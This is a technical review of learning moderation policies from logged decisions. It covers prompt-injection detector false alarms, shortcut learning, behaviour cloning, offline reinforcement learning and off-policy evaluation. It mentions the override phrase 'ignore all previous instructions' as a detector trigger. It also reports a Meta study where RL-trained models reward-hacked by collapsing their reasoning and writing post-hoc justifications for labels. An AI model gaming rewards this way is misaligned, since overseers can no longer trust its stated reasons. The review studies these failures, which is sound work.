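| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts blocked | Harmless prompts with trigger words blocked | Same prompts without the trigger words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
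| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues report that trigger words raise false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure comes from comparing the first two columns, which cover different prompts. The last two columns better isolate the effect of the words, which account for 30 percentage points of ProtectAIv2's false alarms but only about 11 of LakeraGuard's. Something else about these prompts must also have caused LakeraGuard to flag them. Deepset blocks most harmless prompts with or without trigger words.

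Position in the prompt can also act as a trigger, because attacks in the training data often come late. Li and colleagues gave a language model two harmless exam questions in one prompt. After training with a defence called StruQ, the model refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without that training, it refused the second question 4% of the time.

Some recent safety classifiers do much better on Li and Liu's prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma raised no false alarms, while Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three.

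A low false-alarm rate does not by itself show that a detector can tell attacks from harmless prompts, because it may miss most attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) compared two general safety classifiers with detectors they had trained on injections. The general classifiers blocked fewer harmless prompts, but they also caught fewer than half of the attacks.

Shire and Kim's best detector reached an F1 of 0.988 on test data from the same sources as its training data. But it blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security, instructions and similar subjects, which the researchers had selected from public collections. Wrong labels can't explain much of this, because a second person who checked 200 of the harmless prompts without seeing the original labels disagreed with only one label. A stricter threshold wouldn't have solved the problem either, since the detector gave many of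 the harmless prompts scores close to certainty. However, the prompts are deliberately difficult, so 31% is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate in normal use.

The usual remedy is to add to the training data harmless examples that look like attacks. Shire and Kim found that this almost eliminated false alarms on prompts people had written for the test, but many remained on prompts from public collections. The detector may have learned to recognise the style of the added examples. It also did better on template-written text (F1 of 0.997) than on real text (0.983), so a test set full of template-written text would have overstated its performance.

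### When a correlated feature is real evidence

A feature isn't an artifact just because it predicts the label. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, a dog is an animal, so a model that connects the two words has learned something about meaning. Removing every example with a telltale word can also create a new artifact. Removing all contradictions that contain "no", for example, makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

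Li and Liu likewise note that detecting prompt injection depends partly on recognising patterns. An instruction to ignore all previous instructions is often the attack itself. In an analysis of its own classifier's mistakes, *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that opening a prompt with such an instruction triggered a flag even when the rest was harmless, and that many apparent errors came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. In a forum, a user's report is evidence that a post breaks the rules, so a policy that ignored reports would probably be worse.

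One way to tell evidence from an artifact is to change the feature, keep everything else as similar as possible, and check whether the right answer changes. Replacing "animals" with "vehicles" in a sentence about dogs changes the right answer, but replacing "ignore" with "dismiss" in the question about a code warning doesn't. A large change in the detector's score after the second replacement would therefore point to a shortcut. Another way is to keep the suspicious words and change the purpose of the prompt.

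*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applied the reverse version of this test to a language model that reasons before it answers. The researchers paired each of 150 harmful prompts with a generated harmless prompt that contained the same sensitive words. The model refused 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.67% of the harmless ones, so its refusals depended almost entirely on something the paired prompts shared. A version trained to avoid the shortcut still refused 98.00% of the harmful prompts, but only 32.67% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from the same generator that the researchers' training method uses, so the improvement may be smaller on prompts from other sources.

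*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) includes similar pairs in a classifier's training data, so that terms such as "malware" or "chlorine gas" appear under both labels. Asking a classifier to describe the user's intention first is not a reliable substitute. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), classifiers trained to do this sometimes described a harmless intention correctly but still labeled the prompt harmful, apparently because of its keywords.

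For a trace like the locked flag, researchers need to know whether the information existed before the decision, and changing words doesn't help them find out. Hospitals face the same problem with models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics, blood cultures or a lactate test, and a model that uses those orders as input could appear to predict the illness when it is only picking up the doctor's suspicion. Researchers can check for this by scoring only the predictions made before the orders.

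In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, leaving out predictions made after orders for blood cultures and antibiotics lowered the AUC slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of a widely used model from the records company Epic against the time when clinicians recognised the illness. Its AUC at four health systems fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Doctors' orders therefore account for little of these models' AUC. These results don't rule out other weaknesses, such as correlations that differ between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first version had given AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing,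 to 0.83.

A forum can run the same check if its log records when each event happened. The locked-flag rule would have a recall of zero if it were scored only on what each thread contained before a moderator acted, and its developers would know this before using the rule on anyone.

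## What behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning do with flawed labels

Checking when each event happened removes inputs like the locked flag, but it doesn't correct the labels. Behaviour cloning copies the labels' mistakes, and so does reinforcement learning if it rewards matching the label. If the reward is instead based on what happened after each decision, the policy can improve on the moderators, but it can also learn to favour actions they almost never tried.

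### Training a model to copy decisions

Suppose a log holds n threads with T decisions in each. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning looks for the policy π that minimises

L(π) = (1 / nT) Σᵢ Σₜ 1[π(sᵢₜ) ≠ aᵢₜ],

where sᵢₜ is the state at decision t in thread i, aᵢₜ is the logged decision, and 1[…] equals 1 when the policy's decision differs from the logged one and 0 when they match. L is the share of logged decisions that the policy gets wrong. Developers usually minimise the log loss, −log π(a | s), instead. It penalises the model according to how little probability it gave the logged decision: about 0.1 for a probability of 90%, and 4.6 for a probability of 1%.

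When T = 1, as in deciding whether to remove a post, behaviour cloning is ordinary classification. The model's accuracy on held-out posts is then a fair estimate of how often it will agree with the moderators on new posts from the same source. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) calls whoever made the decisions the "expert", as most of this literature does, but doesn't assume that the expert decided well.

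Even agreement with the moderators is hard to measure over a sequence of decisions, because each decision changes the policy's next input. The test uses threads that the moderators' decisions shaped, so agreement may differ on the live forum, where the policy's own decisions shape the threads.

### Causal confusion

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on video of the road and the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of the driver's braking and not its cause. The model matches the driver's recorded decisions well but fails on the road, where the light comes on only after the model brakes. A model trained on video without the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives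 well.

The same thing could happen on a forum. If moderators pin a notice to every thread they warn, and threads with one warning often get a second, a model could learn to warn whenever it sees a notice. Checking timestamps would not catch this rule, because the notice was there before the second warning. But once the policy replaced the moderators, no thread would get a first warning, because the rule only warns threads that already have a notice.

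To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained models on simple control tasks and Atari games, with and without information about the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen. All the models predicted held-out decisions almost perfectly, but those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the model that saw the previous action had a lower prediction error but scored worse in the game.

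They also cite Wang and colleagues, who trained models to drive in the video game GTA V. A model that received the car's past positions predicted held-out decisions better than one that didn't, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when driving, it covered only about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although collision counts varied widely.

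De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then finding out which subset produces a good policy. To find that subset, they either ask the expert about situations in which the policies for different subsets disagree or run those policies and compare their rewards. Both options require information that the log doesn't contain.

### Repeating the last decision

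*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes copying the previous action as the most common form of causal confusion. Its example is a car waiting at a red light. The driver keeps braking until the light turns green, then accelerates. A model that repeats the driver's last action is right at every step except one, but if it drives the car itself, the car never moves. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when consecutive actions are strongly correlated and the model can work out the previous action from its input.

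Both conditions can hold in a moderation log. On a hypothetical forum, a moderator decides after every comment whether slow mode, which makes people wait between comments, should be on. The log holds 100,000 decisions, 10,000 of them with slow mode on. Moderators switch it on 1,500 times and off 1,500 times, so 97% of the decisions repeat the previous one. Even if the log has no field for the previous decision, the gaps between comments reveal it.

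The rule "repeat the last decision" then agrees with the log 97% of the time. Its F1 is also high, at 85%, because it correctly marks 8,500 of the 10,000 comments with slow mode on and wrongly marks only 1,500 others. But it predicts none of the 1,500 decisions to switch slow mode on, which matter most. On the live forum, every thread starts with slow mode off, so the policy never turns it on.

Wen and colleagues found this in six simulated robot tasks. They hid the robots' velocities, so one frame did not contain enough information to act well, and gave the models two consecutive frames. In all six tasks, the trained model's actions were easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's were from the expert's past actions. Some models trained to imitate a running robot never started to move.

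A model with lower prediction error can behave worse. In the task with a one-legged hopping robot, ordinary behaviour cloning had a prediction error of 0.00089 and earned a reward of 293. Wen and colleagues then trained a version that suppresses information about the previous action. They trained a second network to recover that action from the model's internal features, and trained the model to prevent this. The second network also receives the next action, so the model can keep information that the previous and next actions share. This version had more than ten times the prediction error, 0.00948, but earned a reward of 683. Higher error did not always bring higher reward, because when they suppressed all information about the previous action, the error rose to 0.01462 and the reward fell below 683.

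The fix is only partial, since even a further refinement raised the hopping robot's reward to just 1,086, well below the expert's 1,780. Hiding the past altogether is not a good general solution either, because models given two frames outperformed models given one in five of the six tasks. A moderation policy also needs the earlier comments to judge where a thread is heading.

### How mistakes compound

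The worst case that Levine and colleagues describe, in which mistakes grow with the square of the number of decisions, comes from a theorem that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let J(π) be a policy's expected total cost over T decisions, each costing between 0 and 1, and let π* be the expert's policy. If π disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, then

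J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

At each of the T decisions, the policy has a chance of at most about ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may lead to a situation unlike anything in the log, where the policy could keep making mistakes until the end, up to T in total. Multiplying the T decisions by the probability ε and the T possible mistakes gives T²ε.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that comes close to this limit. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and is wrong 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous item. At that rate, the expected number of mistakes over 20 items is 0.2. If the model instead uses its own previous prediction as input, one mistake makes the following predictions wrong too, until a second mistake cancels it. By Kääriäinen's formula, the expected number of mistakes rises to about 1.9 over 20 items and 6.4 over 40. The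 model would still score 99% at both lengths in a test on the log, because the test supplies the correct previous item every time.

Errors compound less when the expert could recover from them. Ross and colleagues give a second bound, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, where u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. u is small if the worst mistake is a needless warning that everyone soon forgets. But if the policy misses the moment when a dispute turns personal, a moderator may be unable to rescue the rest of the thread, so u could be almost as large as T.

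In this second bound, ε is the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, which can't be measured from a log of the moderators' threads. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing data by running the policy and asking the expert what to do in the situations that arise. It then adds the answers to the training data and trains the policy again. A forum could do this, but it would have to let an unfinished policy act on live threads or give moderators more work. The new labels would still reflect the same moderators' judgment.

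More recent theory suggests that compounding can sometimes be avoided. Foster and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning with the log loss can limit its reward shortfall relative to the expert to linear growth in T if the model uses the same parameters at every step and the expert always makes the same decision in the same state. If the total reward has a fixed range, the bound doesn't grow with T. If the expert's decisions in a given state vary, quadratic growth can be unavoidable without further conditions.

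Their main results also assume that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly. A moderation log may break both assumptions. Moderators disagree with one another and may act on things the log doesn't record. Foster and colleagues extend their guarantees to models that can't represent the expert, but leave a thorough study of that case open.

### A reward for matching the label

Reinforcement learning optimises whatever its reward measures. Suppose the reward is 1 when the policy's decision matches the label y(s) and 0 when it doesn't. For a one-off decision, the policy's value is

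V(π) = 1 × P(π(s) = y(s)) + 0 × P(π(s) ≠ y(s)) = P(π(s) = y(s)).

If the reward is 1 for matching the logged label and 0 otherwise, the expected reward per decision is the policy's accuracy on the log, 1 − L(π). The policy with the highest expected reward therefore makes the fewest classification errors, which is also the objective of behaviour cloning. If training replays logged threads with T decisions each, the expected total reward is T times the accuracy. Penalising missed violations more than false alarms gives a weighted accuracy, which still measures agreement with the labels.

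A high return on this reward adds no evidence about a policy's consequences. In the imaginary forum, never warning earns an average reward of 0.90, and the rule based on the locked flag earns 0.986. The two policies that each warn 400 threads both earn 0.94, although one prevents 400 breakdowns and the other none.

Reinforcement learning can still change how a model reaches the label. When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reward makes any reasoning that ends in the right label more likely, even if it is unsound.

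### Reinforcement learning for moderation at Meta

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models this way at Meta. Their three tasks, built from production data, were each to decide whether content broke the platform's rules. The example prompt contains the rules, the content and details of the account, such as its name, stated country and number of followers. A model could use any of these account details as a shortcut, and the reported experiments don't test for that.

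The training method, called GRPO, has the model write a group of N responses to the same prompt. If response i earns the reward Rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Many such methods also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. The researchers set that penalty to zero because the models scored better without it.

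When the reward depended on matching the final label, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some of it became nearly meaningless. Short reasoning earned as much reward as long reasoning if the final label matched. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earned the reward without doing the intended work. They point out that a compiler or a symbolic check can catch a wrong step in code or mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for the steps of a moderation decision.

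The rate of factual errors fell during training only because the model made fewer statements. Its grounding in the content and the rules did not improve, and it increasingly wrote explanations after the fact to fit the label. A moderator who reads such an explanation to decide whether to trust a removal may therefore learn little about what led to the decision.

The problem took a different form depending on whether the models had supervised training on labelled examples before reinforcement learning. Those without it followed their instructions less and less, and sometimes wandered off topic. Those with it kept a neat, step-by-step format but made more factual errors, because they produced plausible arguments for the right label. Other AI models judged both kinds of error, so the measurements depend on how good those judges are.

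As a remedy, Liu and colleagues combined four rewards with equal weights. One was for the right label, one for the required format, one for reasoning of a suitable length, and one for reasoning that met a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the model had correctly compared two profile pictures. A language model or human annotations supplied the rubric score. The results on the first task, with the paper's uncertainty intervals, were:

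| Reward | F1, Qwen 3 8B | F1, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Label, format, length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

Longer reasoning alone didn't improve the first model, so its gain seems to come from the rubric. The size of the gain is uncertain because the intervals overlap. Even the best version of each model had a precision of 0.54, so 46% of the content it flagged carried a "no violation" label. The rubric also rewards reasoning that follows the platform rules, which is useful, but it doesn't measure how a removal affects the people involved.

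Writing out the reasoning also pushed the model's stated probability close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning had usually settled the answer before the model gave it. That makes it hard to choose a threshold, for instance to remove only the clearest violations. On the third task, asking the model for a first decision, then some specific facts, then a final decision raised the share of violations it could catch at 90% precision from 5% to 59%.

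Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from greater consistency. On the second task, reinforcement learning raised a supervised model's accuracy on a single try from 72% to 82%. When success meant getting at least half of 32 tries right, the rate rose only from 77% to 83%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the model choosing more reliably among answers it could already produce.

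For a forum with few reliable labels, the most useful result is that models trained by reinforcement learning alone on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models with supervised training on tens of thousands. The researchers also had a model answer each of 677 training examples six times and kept only the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. (The same model scored 0.61 on this task in the reward experiment, so the two sets of scores are evidently not comparable.) The formula for the advantage helps explain why so few examples were enough. If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the example has no effect on training.

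A smaller training set could have better labels. At Meta, the people who write the rules label the first few hundred examples. Training other reviewers and collecting a few thousand good labels from them takes months. But each mistake has more influence in a set of 61 examples. Filtering by disagreement also drops the examples on which the model contradicts the label every time. Some of those labels are probably wrong, but others may record judgments the model has yet to learn.

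The study measures accuracy only by comparing the model's output with labels, using F1, recall at 90% precision and a related summary of precision and recall. It reports no live outcomes and no randomised comparison on the platform. Its results therefore show how efficiently a model can learn to reproduce expert labels, but not whether the resulting decisions would reduce harm.

### Why rarely tried actions look too good

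A developer can instead reward what followed each decision, such as whether the thread stayed civil. Many offline methods then learn a function Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and letting the policy make the later decisions. For each logged decision, Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the logged reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is over all the actions available in s′, including ones that the moderators rarely or never took there.

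For actions that moderators have rarely tried, the estimate of Q is mostly guesswork. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and choosing the action with the highest estimate favours those that are too high. Suppose that 90% of one kind of thread stay civil if moderators stay out. Moderators have tried four other actions, twice each: a public warning, a private message, slow mode and hiding a comment. With any of these, only 80% of threads stay civil. Each action still has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of a perfect record in its two trials, so the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 1 − 0.36⁴, or 98%. A learner that relies on these averages will almost always pick such an action and predict that 100% of threads will stay civil, when only 80% will.

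In a sequence, the error spreads because the inflated estimate for the sixth comment becomes part of the target for the fifth, which raises the estimates for decisions that lead to the overrated action. The policy learns to prefer those decisions, and the next round of training starts from the inflated values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would try the action, and a lower reward than estimated would bring the estimate down. Levine and colleagues explain that offline training has no such correction, so the errors can accumulate until the policy is arbitrarily bad.

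A bigger log doesn't reliably help. In an experiment that Levine and colleagues reproduce, the policy's real performance rose and then collapsed as training went on, while the learned values kept growing. Adding data did not generally prevent this. More records from the same moderators contain more of the actions they already favour. If the logging policy chose among all actions at random, no action would be rare, and even standard methods could work well. In a hospital, the rarely tried action might be withholding treatment, so a mistaken preference for it would be especially dangerous.

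### Conservative methods

One way to limit the problem is to subtract from each action's reward a penalty that shrinks as the log contains more examples of that action. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyses a method of this kind. In a simplified version, the penalty is 1/√n for an action with n records. An action with two perfect records then scores 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. If the log contains 900 threads in which moderators stayed out, with an average reward of 0.90, staying out scores 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87, and the learner chooses it. However, the penalty also makes the learner reject good actions with little data. An action that always worked would need 57 records to score higher than staying out.

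Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, builds the caution into Q itself. To the usual training error it adds

α × (average Q of actions the current policy prefers − average Q of logged actions).

Minimising this lowers the values of actions that are likely under the policy but rare in the log, and raises the values of logged actions. If α is large enough, then with high probability the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value. The basic proof assumes that the log includes every action in every state it covers, and states with fewer records require a larger α.

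Kumar, Zhou and colleagues show that their method amounts to maximising the estimated return minus a penalty for departing from the logging policy π_β. In each state, the penalty is proportional to

Σₐ π(a | s) × (π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1).

The penalty is zero for a policy that copies the moderators' probabilities. If moderators warn 10% of a certain kind of thread, never warning has a penalty of 1/0.9 − 1 = 0.11, while always warning has a penalty of 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. A policy that intervenes more than the moderators did therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that intervenes less. On a forum whose moderators intervened too rarely, the penalty would preserve some of their mistake.

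Other methods restrict the policy directly. Levine and colleagues distinguish between keeping the new policy's probabilities close to the logging policy's and only forbidding actions that the logging policy almost never took. Keeping the probabilities close can be needlessly strict. If moderators had chosen at random, it would push the new policy to behave partly at random, even where the log clearly showed which action was best. Only forbidding the rare actions would let the policy always take the best of the well-tested ones.

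Whether reinforcement learning is worth the extra effort over behaviour cloning depends on how good the logged decisions were. Kumar, Hong and colleagues derive upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best possible policy. When the log comes from an expert who always decided optimally, and nothing else is known about the task, reinforcement learning has no advantage. When the log contains poor decisions, the bound for cloning includes a term that does not shrink as the log grows, because the model keeps copying those decisions. The bound for conservative reinforcement learning shrinks towards zero as the log grows, but only if the log includes the best policy's decisions often enough to learn from them. If moderators never sent private messages, for example, the model cannot learn the effect of sending one from the log.

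These methods can perform very well. On a simulated walking task with a mixture of random and expert data, conservative Q-learning scored 91.1 on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Behaviour cloning scored 0.7, and no other method tested scored above 2.7. These scores came from running each finished policy in the simulator and adding up its rewards. A forum has no such simulator, so before launch its developers can only estimate a policy's performance from the log. The learned Q is a poor estimate because ordinary training tends to inflate it and conservative training deliberately lowers it.

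## Estimating the value of an untried policy from old decisions

Off-policy evaluation can estimate a candidate policy's value in two basic ways. One reweights the logged outcomes, giving more weight to those from decisions the candidate would also have made. The other fits a model that predicts the outcome of any decision, then averages its predictions for the decisions the candidate would make.

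### Importance sampling

If moderators had tossed a coin to choose between warning and staying out, an evaluator could keep the threads where the coin agreed with the candidate and average their outcomes. Importance sampling removes the need for equal odds, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains. For n one-off decisions, the estimate is

V̂_IS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_β(aᵢ | sᵢ),

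where rᵢ is the reward that followed decision aᵢ in state sᵢ. The denominator is the *propensity*, the probability that the logging policy took the decision it did. The ratio wᵢ is the *importance weight*. If moderators warn one in ten threads of a certain kind and the candidate would warn them all, each warned thread gets a weight of 10, because it also has to stand for nine that the moderators left alone.

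Suppose a forum gives each of 100 threads a 10% chance of a warning, whatever its content, and warns 10 of them. Eight of those 10 stay civil. The estimated value of "always warn" is (10 × 8) / 100 = 0.80. The other 90 threads have a weight of zero, so the estimate uses only 10 records and has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.25.

The method needs known propensities that are above zero for every action the candidate policy might take. Errors in small propensities distort the estimate most. Mistaking a propensity of 2% for 1%, for example, doubles that record's weight from 50 to 100. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) adds that the candidate must not depend on the records used to test it.

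Human moderators don't write down a probability before each decision. Evaluators therefore fit a model to predict the moderators' decisions, as in behaviour cloning, and use its probabilities as propensities. Even with an accurate model, the estimate of the new policy's value is biased if moderators acted on something that affected the outcome but isn't in the log.

A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

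V̂_WIS = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

In the example, chance might have produced 13 warnings instead of 10, with 11 of those threads staying civil. The plain estimate would then be 110 / 100 = 1.10, which is impossible for a share of threads. The weighted estimate would be 110 / 130 = 0.85. The weighted estimate always stays within the range of the logged rewards.

The weighted form is somewhat biased in small samples. With a single record, the weight cancels out and the estimate equals that record's outcome, however unlikely the candidate policy was to make the same decision. The bias disappears as the log grows. The clinical paper *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) calls the weighted form unbiased, but Jiang and Li correctly describe it as biased.

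### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size*, or ESS, measures how many equally weighted records would be as informative as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

If all the weights are equal, the ESS is the number of records. If one record has nearly all the weight, the ESS is close to 1. For the forum that warned 10 of its 100 threads at random, four candidates give:

| Candidate | Weight of each warned thread | Weight of each other thread | ESS |
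|---|---|---|---|
| Warn 10% at random, as before | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Never warn | 0 | 1.11 | 90 |
| Warn 50% at random | 5 | 0.56 | 36 |
| Always warn | 10 | 0 | 10 |

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019), which describes a system in commercial use, recommends monitoring ESS because a small value makes it hard to know how good a policy is. But ESS is calculated only from the weights, so it can be large even when the log is full of wrong labels.

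### Why long threads leave so little evidence

When a thread involves several decisions, its weight is the product of the weights at every step:

Wᵢ = wᵢ₁ × wᵢ₂ × … × wᵢ_T.

Importance sampling then averages Wᵢ times the thread's total reward. A step-wise version multiplies each reward by only the weights up to that point, since later decisions can't affect earlier rewards. This reduces noise if rewards arrive throughout the thread, but not if the only reward comes at the end.

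These products soon become extreme. If the candidate policy is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same decision in the same state, any thread where it disagrees with the moderators even once gets a weight of zero. Suppose a thread has 20 steps and the policy agrees with the moderators 80% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps. It then matches them throughout in 0.8²⁰ of threads, or about 1.2%, so only about 115 of 10,000 such threads have a nonzero weight.

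The surviving threads are also unrepresentative. Suppose half of a forum's threads have 5 decisions and half have 20. If the candidate matches the moderators on every decision in 33% of the short threads and 1.2% of the long ones, 97% of the matching threads are short. In theory, the weights correct for this by giving more influence to the long threads that match, but there may be too few of those threads for the correction to work.

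A candidate policy that randomizes its decisions keeps more of the data, but its weights still multiply across decisions. If moderators warn after 10% of comments and the candidate would warn after 20%, each decision cuts the expected effective sample size (ESS) by about a tenth, leaving roughly 12% after 20 decisions.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

The alternative is to predict outcomes. For one-off decisions, the *direct method* trains a model q̂(s, a) to predict the reward from the state and the action, then computes

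V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) q̂(sᵢ, a).

For each thread in the log, the direct method averages the predicted rewards of the possible actions, weighting each by the probability that the candidate policy would choose it. *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (Sun, Chan and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the most popular approaches.

*Fitted Q-evaluation*, or FQE, extends the idea to sequences. It repeatedly fits Q(s, a) to the target

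r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

and then averages Q over the starting states and the candidate's first decisions. Unlike Q-learning, FQE averages over the candidate's own choices in the next state, so it doesn't pick out overestimated actions at every step. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced the method and reported strong results on a difficult task with many steps.

The learned Q can give much higher estimates than FQE. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used a Korean registry to train policies for prescribing drugs after a stroke. Across about 450 training runs, the learned Q's estimates were between 5 and 131 times as large as those from FQE.

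FQE uses every thread and doesn't need propensities, but it does need a model that predicts well for decisions the log rarely contains. If moderators almost never sent private messages, the model has to extrapolate their outcomes from other cases. A candidate that favours private messages, perhaps because its own training overestimated them, then gets a score that depends mostly on that extrapolation. Jiang and Li point out that this kind of bias is generally hard to measure from the data, and the estimate can look precise while being wrong.

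### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For one-off decisions it is

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ V̂(sᵢ) + wᵢ (rᵢ − q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ],

where V̂(sᵢ) = Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) q̂(sᵢ, a) is the predicted value of letting the candidate decide. The last term is the model's error on the logged decision, multiplied by the importance weight.

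In the unlucky draw, 11 of the 13 warned threads stayed civil. If the model predicts that 90% of warned threads stay civil, it predicts 11.7 civil threads in this draw, so its total error is −0.7. The estimate for "always warn" is then 0.90 + 10 × (−0.7) / 100 = 0.83, compared with 1.10 from plain importance sampling. The result is usually less noisy because the weights now multiply small errors instead of whole rewards.

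The estimator is called doubly robust because its estimate approaches the true value as the log grows if either the propensities or the outcome model is right. This guarantee doesn't apply when both are wrong, which can happen if a reason for warning a thread wasn't recorded.

For sequences, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at each step, working backwards from the end:

V̂ₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ (rₜ + γ V̂ₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)).

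They prove that this is unbiased if the propensities are known, but the weights still multiply from step to step, so even with a perfect Q the estimate can be very noisy when chance strongly affects what happens next. They also prove that in some settings no unbiased estimator can have lower variance, so a different formula may not help.

| Estimator | What it needs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
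| Importance sampling | Correct propensities, above zero wherever the candidate acts | Wild estimates from a few huge weights |
| Weighted importance sampling | The same | Plausible estimates from a few unusual records |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | A model that predicts well for the candidate's decisions | Confident extrapolation to rare decisions |
| Doubly robust | Correct propensities or a correct model, and enough overlap | Noise from the weights, plus bias if both parts are wrong |

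None of the four methods is generally best. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, where they could find a policy's true value by running it 10,000 times. Even the most reliable method, a combination of FQE and importance weighting, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the conditions. Long sequences and large differences between the two policies made every kind of method less accurate. Methods that use propensities were less accurate than simple outcome models when the propensities were poorly estimated, which is a risk for anyone who has to guess how moderators decide.

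### Sepsis treatment as a test case

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed how these problems look on real records. They divided the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis into four-hour steps. At each step, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward came only at the end, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

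The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the log links aggressive treatment to poor outcomes and contains almost no data on minimal treatment. The algorithm therefore favored a rarely tried action over one with a known bad record. A policy learned from a forum's log could have the same flaw. If moderators step in whenever a thread contains threats, and many of those threads break down anyway, the policy may learn to leave threats alone.

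A second policy could only decide when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it chose ventilation noticeably more often than the doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared when the researchers also let it choose fluids and vasopressors. A moderation policy that can only remove posts might remove some for which a warning would have been enough.

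The recommendations also depended heavily on how the researchers summarised a patient's condition. They sorted the measurements into 100 clusters and treated the current cluster as the state. When they repeated the clustering from four other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first one on about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. A developer who sorts threads into clusters by topic and tone could have the same problem, and evaluating one policy once wouldn't reveal it.

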